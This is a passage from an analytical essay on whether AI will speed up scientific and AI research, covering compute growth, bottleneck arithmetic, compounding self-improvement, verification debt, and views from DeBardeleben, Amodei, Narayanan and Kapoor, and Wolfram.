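Part of the slow share may be hardware rather than human work. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third. Together, these increase what the paper calls effective compute about 11-fold a year. Researchers inside a laboratory mostly influence the algorithms. If a model's score on the index rises by the same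 amount each time effective compute doubles, and hardware and spending stay on trend, then for the score to rise 1.9 times as fast, algorithms must improve about three times as fast as before. METR's estimate may therefore understate how much AI has sped up the research itself.

OpenAI's experience in August suggests that computing time is scarce there too. When new security rules restricted work on its Astra models, the computing they used for one kind of training fell by 59% in a week. Increased use by other models offset about 85% of the drop. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, though we can't tell how useful those were.

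### When the formula misleads

The formula applies to a fixed set of steps, but more machine reasoning can change which steps are necessary. Suppose a project consists of 80 weeks of thinking and coding and 20 weeks of experiments. If the thinking and coding go 100 times faster, the project takes 20.8 weeks. If better reasoning also shows that half of the experiments are unnecessary, it takes 10.8 weeks. The speed-up is then 9.3, well above the maximum of 5 that the formula gives for this project. DeBardeleben gives a realistic example, in which a validated simulation rules out many candidates before anyone tests them.

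The formula can also be too optimistic, because faster machines may create more work for people. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Anthropic's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If review time grew in proportion to the amount of code, reviewing would soon take up everyone's time. Anthropic avoids this partly by having Claude also review code.

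The length of a scientific result doesn't show how long it will take to check. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, point out that a short answer may contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while an expert may quickly check a long summary of familiar material. They use "verification debt" for the checking that remains to be done on claims people have already begun to rely on. An early mistake becomes harder to correct as more work depends on it, so a project can seem to be moving quickly until someone finds the mistake.

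### A speed-up that feeds itself

AI research differs from other sciences because the AI it produces can do more of the research. Cotra calculates that if the resulting acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Genewein and colleagues describe superintelligence as a system more capable than large organizations of people.

Whether it compounds depends on two numbers. Suppose that each doubling of AI's efficiency multiplies the research effort available by 2^a, but the next doubling needs 2^d times as much research. The time between doublings then changes by a factor of

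2^(d − a)

If a is 1 and d is 0.5, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, infinitely many would fit into about three and a half years. Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth, and note that in real systems some friction typically slows it long before that point. If a is 0.5 and d is 1, each doubling takes 41% longer than the one before. AI would still help with the research, but not enough to keep progress from slowing.

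AI could double the pace of research once without starting a self-sustaining process. The number d measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Bloom and colleagues, who studied research productivity, estimated the corresponding figure at about 0.2 for computer chips and more than 3 for the whole economy. If AI research resembles chips, even modest help from AI could be enough to start such a process, whereas a value near 3 would make one very unlikely. One year of data from one company isn't enough to tell which value is closer for AI research.

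### What would be scarce in other sciences

DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, asks what would limit science if machines became better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly all scientific work that a computer can do. He doesn't predict when this will happen. His answer is that four things would become scarce:

- **Selection:** deciding which questions and proposals deserve attention.
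- **Physical access:** getting samples, observations and time on instruments.
- **Validation:** working out which claims the evidence supports.
- **Institutional choice:** deciding whether to act on a result, and who answers for the consequences.

He illustrates them with a search for a material that can survive extreme conditions. Agents propose 10,000 compositions and use simulations to reduce them to 40. The program chooses six to make, but only two fit into the instrument's schedule. Someone then has to connect the measurements with calibration records and the material's history before anyone can call the material a success. A project leader may also have to choose between the candidate that would teach researchers the most and the one an urgent project needs. As in Weitzman's model, more proposals at the start would do little for the later steps.

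More reasoning may also stop producing new ideas. DeBardeleben cites an experiment in which a program built a network of concepts over up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, its new concepts were no farther from its starting point than earlier ones, although it kept finding connections among them. He suggests that a real-world test or a fresh starting point may then be more useful than another round. He also warns that a hundred proposals can each look plausible and all depend on the same mistaken assumption. He would therefore reserve some laboratory time for experiments that could overturn the current view.

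DeBardeleben raises a serious objection to his own argument. Selecting proposals and validating claims involve reasoning, so capable agents should make them easier too. He replies that a model can't supply a measurement that nobody has made, and that authority has to come from an institution.

This reply works for physical access and institutional choice, but it undercuts much of the case for selection and validation. Some kinds of checking already take little effort. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model is given a published paper's code and data and has to reproduce its results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the test fifteen months later. But rerunning an analysis can't show whether the original measurements were sound, so validation will remain slow wherever it needs new measurements. Institutional choice is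 scarce in a different way, because governments and laboratories could change their procedures if they wanted faster decisions. DeBardeleben also has some stake in the conclusion, because a national laboratory's advantage lies in its facilities and its authority.

### Amodei's faster forecast

Amodei's 2024 essay on the returns to intelligence lists similar constraints in addition to the slow growth of cells. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have many theories but few new measurements to choose between them. Some systems are so chaotic that even a much better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead. Laws and people's caution slow progress, and physics sets absolute limits.

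He nevertheless expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, because intelligence can find ways around many of these limits over time. For example, researchers might develop experiments on cells that replace slower ones on animals. The bottleneck formula allows this tenfold speed-up only if the steps that AI can't accelerate currently take up less than a tenth of the time. His forecast therefore depends on making clinical trials and experiments faster. He argues that trials are slow partly because many drugs barely work, and that a highly effective drug would take less time to test. That is plausible for a drug with quick effects, but less so for one that has to prevent a disease over decades.

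Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2025 that AI could slow science instead. They compare the production of papers to traffic on a highway with a toll booth. Adding lanes doesn't help if the booth is causing the delay, and it may lengthen the queue. They also worry about scientists using tools they don't understand. In an earlier survey, they found 17 fields in which researchers had let information from the test data get into the training data, a mistake called data leakage that makes a program seem more accurate than it is.

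The toll booth bottleneck describes mathematics well after OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts at once. METR's findings about Anthropic are evidence against a similar bottleneck in AI research, but AI companies have an advantage that most sciences lack. They can run a standard test on a new model and soon see whether it has improved. A biologist with a new theory of aging may wait decades for an equally clear answer. If AI users also concentrate on the same few topics, much of the additional work could be redundant.

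### Computations without a shortcut

In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram argues that some questions would take a long time to answer even for a mind with unlimited knowledge. One of his examples is rule 30, a program that colors rows of cells black or white. A cell turns black if the cell to its upper left is black or if at least one of the cells directly above and to its upper right is black, but not if both conditions are true. Starting from a single black cell, this rule produces a pattern so irregular that, in general, the only known way to find out what it looks like far down is to work through the rows.

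Wolfram thinks of everything that happens in nature, and any prediction of it, as a computation. In his view, neither brains nor AI systems can do a fundamentally more sophisticated kind of computation than nature does, so they can't always predict an outcome before it happens. He calls this limit computational irreducibility. Science succeeds because even irreducible systems have some regular features that people can predict with little work. He expects AI to help find more of these.

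To test whether AI could find shortcuts, he trained a neural network on 32 million examples of a similar system of cells. It predicted the simple parts correctly but got the complicated parts only roughly right. The evidence is limited because the network had only about 800,000 parameters, far fewer than a modern language model. His general principle is a hypothesis, and nobody has proved that rule 30 has no shortcut. But computer scientists have proved that some problems can't be solved in fewer than a certain number of steps, so he is right that such limits exist.

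It is less clear how much computationally irreducible systems, such as rule 30, matter to working scientists, who often need only an approximate answer. Where they need an exact answer, a faster computer would produce it sooner, but reading more papers would not help. People don't need a better brain to understand rule 30, since a child could follow any single step of it.
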